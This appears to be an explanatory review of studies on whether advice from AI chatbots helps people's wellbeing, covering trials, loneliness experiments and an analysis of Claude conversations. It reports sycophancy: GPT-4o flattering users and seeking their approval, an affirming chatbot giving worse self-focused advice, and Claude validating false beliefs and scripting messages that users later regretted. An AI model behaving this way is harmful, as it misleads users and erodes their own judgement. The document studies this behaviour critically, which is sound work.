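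An AI grader scored GPT-4o's replies from 0 to 3 on five kinds of sycophancy. The overall score did not predict whether users followed the advice, but two of the five individual scores did. Each extra point for flattery was associated with about 50% higher odds of following the advice, and each extra point for seeking the user's approval with about 60% higher odds. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the estimates are imprecise. The link could also arise because users who are enthusiastic about a suggestion draw more praise from the chatbot and are more likely to act on it.

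A later experiment gives better evidence because it assigned the flattery at random. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Some regularly discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral or a challenging version. People with the affirming version reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They also felt better after the conversations, although the three versions did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing.

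The dilemmas in that trial make the result more worrying. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The affirming version gave more self-focused advice than the others, which means people were more willing to act on advice that was probably worse. People don't always act on their intentions, but in the UK trial, intention was the best predictor of whether they reported acting.

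### Does knowing more about the user make advice more persuasive?

Of the three instructions, only personalisation clearly changed how often people followed the advice, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one extra person in 24. The amount of advice doesn't explain the difference, because personalised conversations did not contain more of it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personalisation let the model fit its suggestions to the user's circumstances, which made them more feasible and useful. They think the effect could be larger with commercial chatbots, which may remember hundreds of conversations.

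But the evidence for this effect is thin. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be almost nothing. The researchers also tested three instructions, their combinations and several outcomes, which made it more likely that one result of this size would appear by chance. They argue that false positives are less of a concern with their Bayesian analysis, but that is true mainly when Bayesian methods pull uncertain estimates towards zero or towards each other, and theirs did so only weakly.

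Even if the effect is real, it may have come from people feeling understood rather than from better advice. A chatbot that mentions someone's age or job may seem to understand them, and they may trust it more for that reason. As with the sham pain machine, that impression may have been enough by itself, and the trial had no group that could separate the two causes.

A newer Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), at first found almost the opposite. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user. After the first day, people with either personalised version reported being less receptive to the advice than the third group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations.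 Receptiveness then rose in all three groups, and the gap had narrowed considerably by the last day.

On the first day, the version with a memory had no personal information to draw on and differed from the ordinary version only in its instructions about how to personalise. Those instructions must have put people off, although Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. Personalisation may therefore help or hurt depending on how the chatbot does it.

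The two trials also measured different things. The daily questions in the DeepMind trial came closer to measuring trust, because people answered them right after a conversation. In the UK trial, people reported weeks later whether they had acted on the advice. Someone could find a chatbot presumptuous during a conversation and still follow its advice later.

The DeepMind trial also tested overreliance directly. At the end, participants judged an AI's suggestions of unusual uses for a household object, some of which were impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. Neither personalised version led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, people who had used the version with a memory accepted more of the plausible ones. These results may not extend to personal advice, because it is easier to see that a use for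 an object is impossible than that advice about a partner is wrong.

### Followers felt better, whatever the advice was about

At the follow-up, the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who had followed the advice scored 1.00 points higher than those who had not, which is a large difference on this scale. Without a control group, it would have looked like good evidence that the advice worked.

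Among the controls, though, followers scored 0.98 points higher. Advice about a hobby seemed to make its followers feel better as much as advice about a troubled marriage or poor sleep did. The average ratings of the two groups as a whole also did not clearly differ.

Several explanations fit this pattern:

- Both kinds of advice may really have helped the people who followed them, and by similar amounts.
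- People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, as Luettgau and colleagues point out.
- People who try to please researchers may say that they followed the advice and also that it helped.
- People may have kept following advice that seemed to work and dropped the rest, so that the good experience came first.

The answers can't show which of these is right. The advice deserves the credit in the first case but may have done nothing in the second and third.

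The wording adds to the problem because people who had not followed the advice also rated how much "the advice you followed" had helped, and it is hard to know what they meant. Some may have given a low rating because they had nothing to rate, which would create a gap between followers and others even if following the advice made no difference to anyone's mood. Few people seem to have chosen the two lowest ratings, so the question is of little use for telling good advice from bad. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that the lack of low ratings is also why a statistical model designed for rating scales failed to work.

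### What happened to wellbeing

The researchers also measured wellbeing by combining answers to 90 questions about mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life into one score, with a standard deviation of about 1. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points worse than the controls, relative to where they had started. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which could easily be due to chance.

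The early difference is not surprising, since talking about a difficult relationship for 20 minutes is less cheering than talking about gardening. Facing a problem can be unpleasant and still worthwhile, but if these conversations had been worthwhile, some benefit should have appeared later. The 95% interval at follow-up runs from −0.07 to 0.04, so any average advantage over talking about hobbies was probably very small.

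This measure could still have missed a benefit. The score covers so much of a person's life that one conversation was unlikely to change it much. Someone who asked about sleep and then slept better might change only a few of their 90 answers. Some advice, such as how to look for a new job, might also take longer than three weeks to help. Asking each person about the problem they had raised would have given the trial a better chance of finding an effect.

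People who followed the advice again did better than people who didn't, by 0.11 points at follow-up among those who had discussed a problem and by 0.17 among the controls. These differences are small compared with the full point on the "feel better" question, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. People who credited the advice with making them feel better had changed only a little on a measure that didn't mention the advice.

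Personalised advice led to slightly better wellbeing at follow-up than advice without personal information (by 0.05 points), but people who received it did no better than the control group. There was also no such benefit in a longer trial by a team that included some of the same researchers. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave some of 2,028 UK adults a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. After four weeks, its memory had made no difference to their emotional or social health.

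Averages can hide harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many got worse. In each group, roughly 6 to 8% moved above the usual cut-off for possible depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms. The rates were about the same for people who had discussed problems and those who had discussed hobbies, so being more depressed two weeks after asking a chatbot for advice doesn't in itself show that the advice was the cause.

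### A comparison without a silent group

The trial supports the claim that one conversation about a problem was no better for wellbeing than one about a hobby. The article's title makes a broader claim, that AI advice "does not improve" people's wellbeing. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

Conversations about hobbies are also a demanding comparison. Many people in the control group received suggestions for things they enjoy, and 59.5% said they had followed them. Encouraging someone to spend more time on a hobby may itself be good wellbeing advice, perhaps better than much of what a chatbot can say about a difficult boss. The trial would have found no difference whether both conversations helped a little or neither helped at all.

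Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* draws a stronger conclusion, citing the trial as a reason to prefer a wise friend or a human therapist, but the trial included neither. Adding a group that stays away from chatbots can also change the conclusions. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants than after a single day.

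### A larger version with two more models

GPT-4o was already more than a year old when the trial took place. In August 2026, Luettgau and colleagues released an enlarged version that added Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro, according to a summary on a personal Japanese website, ぱふぅ家のホームページ, *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026). The main results barely changed:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
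| Followed advice about a problem | 75.6% | 75–79%, depending on the instructions |
| Followed advice about a hobby | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed advice about very severe problems | 62% | 64% |
| Followed high-stakes advice | over 60% | over 65% |
| Replies judged potentially harmful before filtering | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| Participants who would have seen such a reply | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Lasting benefit over hobby talk | None found | None found with any model |

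The new version also clears up a confusing point in the first, where the researchers wrote both that personal advice temporarily reduced wellbeing and that conversations temporarily raised it. In the larger sample, wellbeing rose briefly after both kinds of conversation, so the "reduction" seems to have been a smaller rise.

Results were similar with three models, so the findings are less likely to depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. This is not an independent replication, because the same team used the same design and the larger sample may include the original participants. The share of participants affected hardly changed, so the rise in potentially harmful replies could come from the added models or from a different way of counting.

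### Did people trust the chatbot too much?

Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed high-stakes suggestions about as often as low-stakes ones, and concluded that users may be poorly calibrated in how far they rely on the advice. An AI grader rated the stakes of the main suggestion in each conversation by how serious its consequences could be, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. The researchers see the finding as a safety problem and recommend that developers build in protections instead of relying on users' discretion.

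But in the researchers' data, potentially harmful replies were no more common when the stakes were higher or the problem was more severe. If the advice was equally good at every level of stakes and severity, following it equally often could be well calibrated.

One could answer that people should demand better advice when they have more to lose. This is true only in some cases. Suppose that good advice would bring a gain G and bad advice a loss L. Following it makes sense if the chance that it is good is higher than

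L / (G + L)

When the possible gain from following advice equals the possible loss, the advice is worth following if it has just over a 50% chance of being good. This is still true if both are ten times larger. The required chance rises only when the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain, and it reaches 80% when the loss is four times the gain. People should therefore be most careful with steps they can't take back, such as resigning or ending a marriage. The researchers' measure of stakes combines reversibility with the size of the consequences and the time required, so it can't show whether people were more careful with irreversible steps.

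People followed advice most often when their problems were moderately severe and least often when they were very severe. This may reflect caution, or very severe problems may be harder to act on. In the larger trial, people were also slightly less likely to follow advice as problems became more serious and the stakes rose, which further weakens the claim that users did not adjust for severity or stakes. Most participants raised relatively low-stakes issues, so the trial provides little evidence about potentially life-changing decisions.

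The low rate of harmful replies is another reason to think that participants were sensible to follow the advice often. In the first version, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply, and the filter blocked those replies. If nearly everything a chatbot suggests is safe and easy to try, people have little reason to be selective. Someone who follows three out of four suggestions may waste some time but is unlikely to come to much harm.

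The figure of 0.09% has weaknesses, though. The researchers reviewed only the replies that the filter had flagged, so the figure leaves out any harmful replies that the filter missed. The filter had classified 96% of test examples correctly, but those examples left out the middle grade of harm, where the judgement is hardest. The filter also learned from the grades of experts who often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health. A reply can also look harmless to any expert but be wrong for a user who left out an important fact, such as what they had said to start the quarrel.

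Advice can also be safe without being good. Someone who spends a fortnight on a harmless breathing exercise, when they would otherwise have had a useful talk with their manager, has relied on the chatbot too much, and a filter for harmful advice would not detect this. The trial found no lasting benefit from the advice over conversations about hobbies, so this kind of over-reliance may have been common.

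To test calibration properly, researchers would have to vary the quality of the advice and see whether people follow the better advice more. Giving people bad advice about their real problems would be hard to justify, but researchers can use invented problems instead. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people were as persuaded by AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas as by human advice, even though they rated the human advisers as more trustworthy. Akbulut and colleagues report that when the researchers varied how well the AI justified its advice, people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. People can therefore be selective when the flaw is visible in the reasoning. In the UK trial, GPT-4o probably gave sensible-sounding reasons whether or not its advice suited the person, so participants would have had few visible flaws to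 help them reject unsuitable advice.

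## Trials of whether repeated use helps

The UK trial followed people after a single conversation, which may be too little to change how someone feels weeks later. People who like a wellbeing tool may return to it every day, so several research teams have had people use a chatbot repeatedly for two to six weeks. One team instead paid people to stop using AI.

How much reliance each trial could justify depends on its comparison group, because a chatbot that helps more than doing nothing may still help much less than seeing a friend.

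### What the trials compared

Three of the trials tested tools designed for wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Flourish, an app whose chatbot recommends activities. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a therapy-based chatbot, with ordinary ChatGPT. *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran, Kubb and colleagues, 2024) tested Zenny, a scripted WhatsApp chatbot.

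Other teams studied more open-ended conversation. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to talk to an AI about personal matters every day. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, compared a chatbot with a fellow student at the University of British Columbia. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, studied four weeks of ChatGPT use. The table also includes the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues and a trial by Zhao and colleagues, who had people give up AI assistants.

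| Trial | People and length | What they used | Compared with | Result (sizes in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students, 6 weeks | Flourish | Waiting list | More positive mood (0.33), no clear change in depression, anxiety or stress |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults, 3 weeks | ChatMind or ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | Lower depression scores (0.47 and 0.44), no clear change in anxiety or wellbeing |
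| Foran and colleagues | 1,345 US adults, about a month | Zenny | Three self-help websites | Wellbeing rose about equally in both groups |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 28 days | Daily personal conversations with any AI tool | Usual behaviour | More loneliness, lower life satisfaction |
| Li and colleagues | 296 new students, 2 weeks | A supportive chatbot | Texting a student, or a short journal | Loneliness fell only among those texting a student |
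| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 4 weeks | ChatGPT by text or voice | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Greater trust went with greater emotional dependence |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, 4 weeks | Chatbots from cold to very warm | Each other, and a single conversation | No clear benefit to emotional or social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | No AI assistants | One day without them | Slightly less loneliness (0.10) |

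### Tools built for wellbeing

The Flourish app asks how the user feels, and its chatbot, Sunnie, discusses the feeling and recommends an activity, such as journalling, a nature walk or giving someone a compliment. The app also awards badges and sends a weekly summary of the user's moods. Cachia and colleagues asked students to use it at least two days a week. After six weeks, the app group's positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher than the waiting-list group's. If moods follow a bell curve, about 63 in 100 app users would score above the waiting-list group's average, compared with 50 in 100 in the waiting-list group.

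That is a worthwhile benefit from an app that took students about 5 to 20 minutes a week. But a placebo effect could explain some of the difference, since a waiting list doesn't control for expectations. The app group also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing (broadly, how well someone's life is going). These results only just reached statistical significance, and with so many outcomes some may be due to chance. Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on. Without the waiting list for comparison, the app would have seemed responsible for the whole fall in its group, when it caused at most the difference between the two groups.

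About 74% of the app group and 70% of the waiting list answered the final survey. Only 43% of the app group kept to two days of use a week throughout. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts of interest.

ChatMind asks about the user's problem and then helps them find a small step towards solving it, an approach called solution-focused therapy. Kuta and colleagues recruited 185 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analysed data from 147 of them. They asked one group to complete nine ChatMind sessions in three weeks, and another to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. On a questionnaire scored out of 27, depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with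 ChatGPT than they did among people who only filled in questionnaires. Both figures are below the 3.3 points or so that researchers commonly treat as the smallest change that matters to patients. A second depression questionnaire showed no clear improvement with either chatbot.

The trial found no significant difference between the two chatbots on any measure. It was too small to show that they are equally good, since the 95% interval for the difference in the main depression score runs from 0.46 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. But it gives users no reason to trust an app more just because its makers built it around a therapy.

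Many people dropped out, but the article gives two different counts. In the text, 92 of the 147 answered the final survey, but a table lists only 71 as having stayed in the trial. People with a more favourable view of AI were more likely to answer, so the results may over-represent those who expected the chatbots to help. Public grants paid for the trial. Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and had helped develop the app, but researchers with no ties to the company analysed the data.

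Zenny is a scripted chatbot with 40 short modules on subjects such as relationships, relaxation and setting goals. Foran and colleagues compared it with links to three websites that gave similar advice. After about a month, wellbeing had risen by 5.9 points out of 100 with Zenny and 5.6 with the websites. They conclude that the chatbot was as effective as the websites, but neither may have had any effect. Participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and their wellbeing averaged only 43 out of 100 at the start. Some of the rise could therefore be regression to the mean, but the trial can't show how much because it had no group that went without help.

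The Zenny trial was also a weak test of using a chatbot, because only 375 of the 949 people assigned to Zenny interacted with it in the first 30 days. Of all participants, 43% answered the final questionnaire. Meta funded the trial, and Meta employees programmed Zenny.

People who used the Zenny chatbot on more days improved more. Foran and colleagues take this as a sign that engagement matters, but it was the only significant result in 18 tests linking the chatbot's records to improvement, and chance alone would produce about one. Satisfaction at the end of the trial was more closely related to improvement, perhaps because people who feel better rate a tool more highly.

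Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot called Therabot as a mental health treatment in a 2025 randomised trial, so the results bear less directly on advice about everyday problems. Foran and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which chatbots helped people with clinical or near-clinical symptoms more than they helped other people. A patient could therefore be right to trust a tool that does little for someone with everyday problems.

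For a student who would otherwise do nothing, the Flourish result is a fair reason to try the app for a few weeks. But the trial tested the chat, activities, reminders and badges as one package, so the result isn't a reason to accept any particular suggestion. Some suggestions could be useless even though the package helped on average. The Zenny evidence gives someone who already uses a good self-help website no reason to expect more from a scripted chatbot.

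### General chatbots and loneliness

Participants in the French experiment had much less guidance. They chose their own AI tool and talked to it at least once a day about their experiences, feelings, goals or worries. Fréget and colleagues wrote in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) that these conversations might help people think through their problems and make them more ready to spend time with others, or might keep them dwelling on their problems and replace time with others.

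Fréget and colleagues found that loneliness and depressed mood rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that people also spent less time with friends and family.

The experiment's size makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it also means that a reliable effect could be small. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish, which would give them a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Hardly anyone would notice a difference that small in their own life. The researchers relied on participants to report how often they talked to the AI and did not collect the conversations.

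A more basic problem is that the control group carried on as usual. Anyone who has to examine their feelings every day for a month may notice their loneliness more, whether or not they use a chatbot. A group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have helped separate the effect of the chatbot from that of daily reflection.

Li and colleagues had one group of students keep a journal, writing only one sentence a day. The others exchanged daily messages with either a randomly chosen fellow student or Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. After two weeks, the students who had texted Sam were as lonely as the journal group, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Only those who had texted a fellow student were less lonely than at the start.

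UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to show care in return when they were talking to a person. Li suggests that being able to support someone else is part of what makes people feel less lonely.

Metko, who summarised the study in a newsletter, notes that the student pairs met in person at the beginning, so a new student in that group gained an acquaintance they might run into on campus. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a new acquaintance reduces loneliness more than a chatbot does, but weaker evidence that the same messages would help less if an AI wrote them.

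Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. The two-week group's emotional state did not clearly change at either point.

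In the one-day group, 74% of people completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86% in the two-week group. One likely reason is that the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to account for the difference in completion rates and got similar results.

This trial provides little evidence about the quality of AI advice on personal problems. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up just 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can apparently reduce human contact even when its answers are good, because people no longer need to ask anyone else.

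### Feeling better now and feeling better later

Chatbots do much better in studies that measure people straight after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, tested 15-minute conversations. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. People who had such a conversation every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect, and one instructed to be useless had none.

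The students who texted Sam were also in a less negative mood right after the exchanges, as were those who texted a person, but they were no less lonely two weeks later. In the French experiment, people rated their AI conversations as pleasant on average, even though the month of conversations left them lonelier.

These results are compatible, because someone could truthfully report feeling better every evening and still become lonelier. A pleasant conversation may lift a person's mood for an hour before it returns to normal, and 28 such hours don't necessarily make for a better month. If a few of the conversations replace dinner with a friend, the person may also lose contact with people who would have kept them company later.

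Short-term relief can still be worth having for a user who can't sleep at 2 a.m. and has nobody to call, but the later results matter more to someone deciding whether to use the chatbot every day.

### Why the results differ

One plausible reason is that Flourish is designed to push users towards other people, for example by suggesting that they thank or compliment someone, while the French participants were told only to keep talking to the AI. Cachia and colleagues think this focus on action outside the app contributed to their results, but no trial has tested the idea by comparing Flourish with a version without the social activities. In the one direct comparison between a purpose-built chatbot and a general one, ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind.

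The comparison group probably matters as much. The clearest benefits came from trials that compared a chatbot with a waiting list or with questionnaires alone. Zenny showed no advantage over good websites. Foran and colleagues also describe a Polish trial that compared a chatbot called Fido with a self-help book, and symptoms of depression and anxiety fell in both groups. The French experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because its control group received nothing and still did better.

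The benefits also differed between trials. Flourish improved positive mood but not depression, whereas ChatMind and ChatGPT lowered one depression score without clearly improving wellbeing. The tools may do different things, or some outcomes may have improved by chance because each team measured several. Users therefore have reason to be wary of a claim that a tool "improves mental health" and to look for results on the problem they have.

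All these trials were also short enough that novelty could have affected the results. In the Flourish trial, 96% of students used the app at least once in the first two weeks, but only 76% did in the last two. Kirk and colleagues measured the change more finely by having people rate their chatbot after each of 20 conversations. They had adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the end. A one-week trial would have overestimated how much people keep enjoying a warm chatbot.

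In most of these trials, people talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. The French participants had to find something personal to discuss every day, even when nothing was troubling them. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, and requiring daily conversations could make that more likely. Someone who opens a chatbot only after a quarrel may benefit more, or may be more vulnerable to having their grievance confirmed. Trials with assigned use can't show which, because they average over good and bad days.

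### Whether heavy use causes loneliness

Outside these comparisons, much of the evidence against chatbots is correlational. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants partly chose how much they used ChatGPT. According to a passage that Gizmodo quotes, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This does not show that use made them lonely, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

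Following people for longer helps to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) summarises the findings as showing that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use may make them lonelier over time. But another event can still produce the same pattern. Someone whose relationship ends in March may start confiding in a chatbot in April and feel lonelier by summer because shared friends have drifted away, even if the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness.

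*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and linked sustained companionship with lower wellbeing and less human contact. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 returned about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about those who didn't return.

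The trial that took AI away partly tested whether heavy use causes loneliness. If heavy use does, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no link between how long people used AI each day and how much they benefited, although people who had held an account for longer benefited more. All the participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and estimated their own time, so the trial could have missed a difference between light and heavy use. Still, the results suggest that how far AI has become part of someone's routine may matter more than the minutes they spend on it.

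### Trust and emotional dependence

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. Trust and emotional dependence are still different, since a user can trust an app's advice about sleep without missing the app when it is down, or feel lost without a chatbot whose advice they consider fairly ordinary.

The researchers did not assign people to high or low trust, so trust could be a cause or a result of dependence on the chatbot. Trusting users may confide more and come to need it. People who already need it may prefer to believe that it is reliable because doubting it would be uncomfortable. Some people may also easily trust and become attached to both humans and machines.

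Kirk and colleagues come closer to showing a cause, because they randomly assigned the chatbot's warmth. Warmth increased attachment. On 0 to 100 scales, people with a warm chatbot felt 10 points better understood than those with a cool one, and were 6 points sadder when the conversations ended. They also scored nearly 3 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. But they rated it no more helpful, so their extra reliance is hard to defend as well calibrated.

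Participants' attachment to the chatbot also grew over the month while their enjoyment fell. Sadness at parting increased by about 2 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, while the feeling of being understood fell by nearly as much. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also see in some unhealthy habits. The comparison may be too strong, because the rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, and people can feel sad when something ends without being dependent on it.

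The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics scored nearly 9 points higher on reliance than those assigned to discuss politics, and the gap widened over the four weeks. Yet they rated the chatbot 4 points less helpful. Some of the gap in reliance is unsurprising, since a conversation about a quarrel produces more advice to act on than one about tax policy.

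## Records of real conversations and surveys of users

In most of the trials, researchers asked people to talk to a chatbot. Records of ordinary use show what people choose to ask and how they respond to the answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

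They looked for conversations in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, the user with the bad day might tell the assistant that a friend has stopped replying. If the assistant agrees that the friend must be angry, it may distort the user's beliefs. If it calls the friend "toxic" and tells the user to put themselves first, it may replace the user's own view of what friends owe each other. If it writes a message ending the friendship and the user sends it unchanged, the user may have acted against their own values.

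A transcript rarely shows what a person values, or whether the friend really is angry. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for distortion, which they rated from none to severe. The table combines their definitions with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study:

| What the chatbot may distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
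| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are averages over all uses of Claude, including software development, which featured in about 40% of conversations and almost never raised a concern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. Someone who uses a general chatbot for wellbeing is therefore much more likely to have such a conversation than the overall rates suggest.

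### How far to trust the rates

AI models, not people, read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model removed those that were plainly irrelevant, such as technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with human ones on a test set, and over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

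Small error rates also matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, about two thirds of the conversations it rated severe would be mistakes. The first model also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on, which lowers the measured rates. Sharma and colleagues say the method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

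A high rating doesn't mean the advice was bad, either. Someone who regularly asks "what should I do" about important decisions can count as a moderate case for actions, even if every answer was sensible. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser is often reasonable, as when a patient defers to a doctor. Their ratings for values and actions therefore come closer to measuring reliance than overreliance. The ratings for beliefs depend more on what the chatbot did, such as whether it corrected a mistake or endorsed it.

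In the recorded conversations, users had usually asked for the verdicts they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they seldom objected to the answers. False beliefs arose mainly because the chatbot validated what the user already thought, and rarely because it invented facts. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, which the user can't easily check.

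When users delegated actions to the chatbot, it most often wrote complete scripts for them, especially for personal relationships. In one group of conversations, it wrote full romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions such as waiting three to four hours before sending. Users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. Transcripts don't record what people do outside the chat, so users may have shown some drafts to a friend first.

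### Thumbs-up now, regret later

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same risk ratings to more than 500,000 of these conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for distortion of beliefs, values and actions, and it fits the experiments in which people preferred replies that took their side.

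The researchers then looked at conversations in which the distortion seemed to have happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-up fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on values that weren't their own, but stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief.

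These ratings are only weak evidence that people like risky advice until they try it, because the two sets come from different conversations and nobody rated the same advice before and after acting on it. The method also identified distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and a person who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who sent a drafted message and were happy with the result would not have counted as cases, so the low ratings can't show how often people regret acting on a chatbot's advice.

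In the records, some users later regret following a script, which a rating given while reading it could not have reflected. Sharma and colleagues found signs of regretted or otherwise distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600 of the 1.5 million conversations they sampled. They consider this a minimum, since people who regret a message may never return to say so. They found no cases of distorted values in that sample, so the ratings for such cases probably come from a small number of conversations.

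The finding about false beliefs is more robust in one respect, because identifying these cases did not depend on users expressing regret. Users had said things like "you've opened my eyes", and most went on believing what was false. Some had acted on it by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages.

This suggests that asking for feedback later would correct mistakes only when events can contradict the advice and the user is able to notice. If a user sends a drafted message and the friend blocks them, the user knows something they didn't know when they approved the draft. A wellbeing tool could record this by asking the next day, although the friend might have blocked them after any message. But a user who has come to believe that the friend secretly dislikes them may take silence as proof and a friendly reply as pretence. They would still say a week later that the chatbot had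 helped them understand the friendship.

A tool that learns from ratings will therefore tend to favour confident verdicts and ready-made scripts if those ratings are collected while the user is still reading. However, developers of general chatbots don't usually train on raw ratings alone. They often train a preference model, a separate model that scores possible replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on 360 invented prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to select the best. The selected replies encouraged users to give up their judgement about as often as replies chosen at random. That is better than the thumbs-up figures would suggest, but this part of the training did nothing to discourage such replies.

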